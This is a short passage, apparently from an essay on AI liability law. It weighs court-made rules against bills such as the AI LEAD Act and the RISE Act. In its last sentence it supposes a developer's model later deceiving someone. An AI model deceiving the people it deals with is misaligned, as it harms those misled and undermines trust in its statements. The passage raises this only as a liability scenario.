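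Judges could therefore improve the law without a new statute, but they would have to wait for suitable cases. As Weil notes, a court can't announce a rule in advance, and companies change what they do because they expect to have to pay. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act want opposite changes, but both complain in their bills that liability for AI is too uncertain. A developer deciding today whether to spend $500 million on a safety delay can't tell which rule a court will apply if its model later deceives someone.
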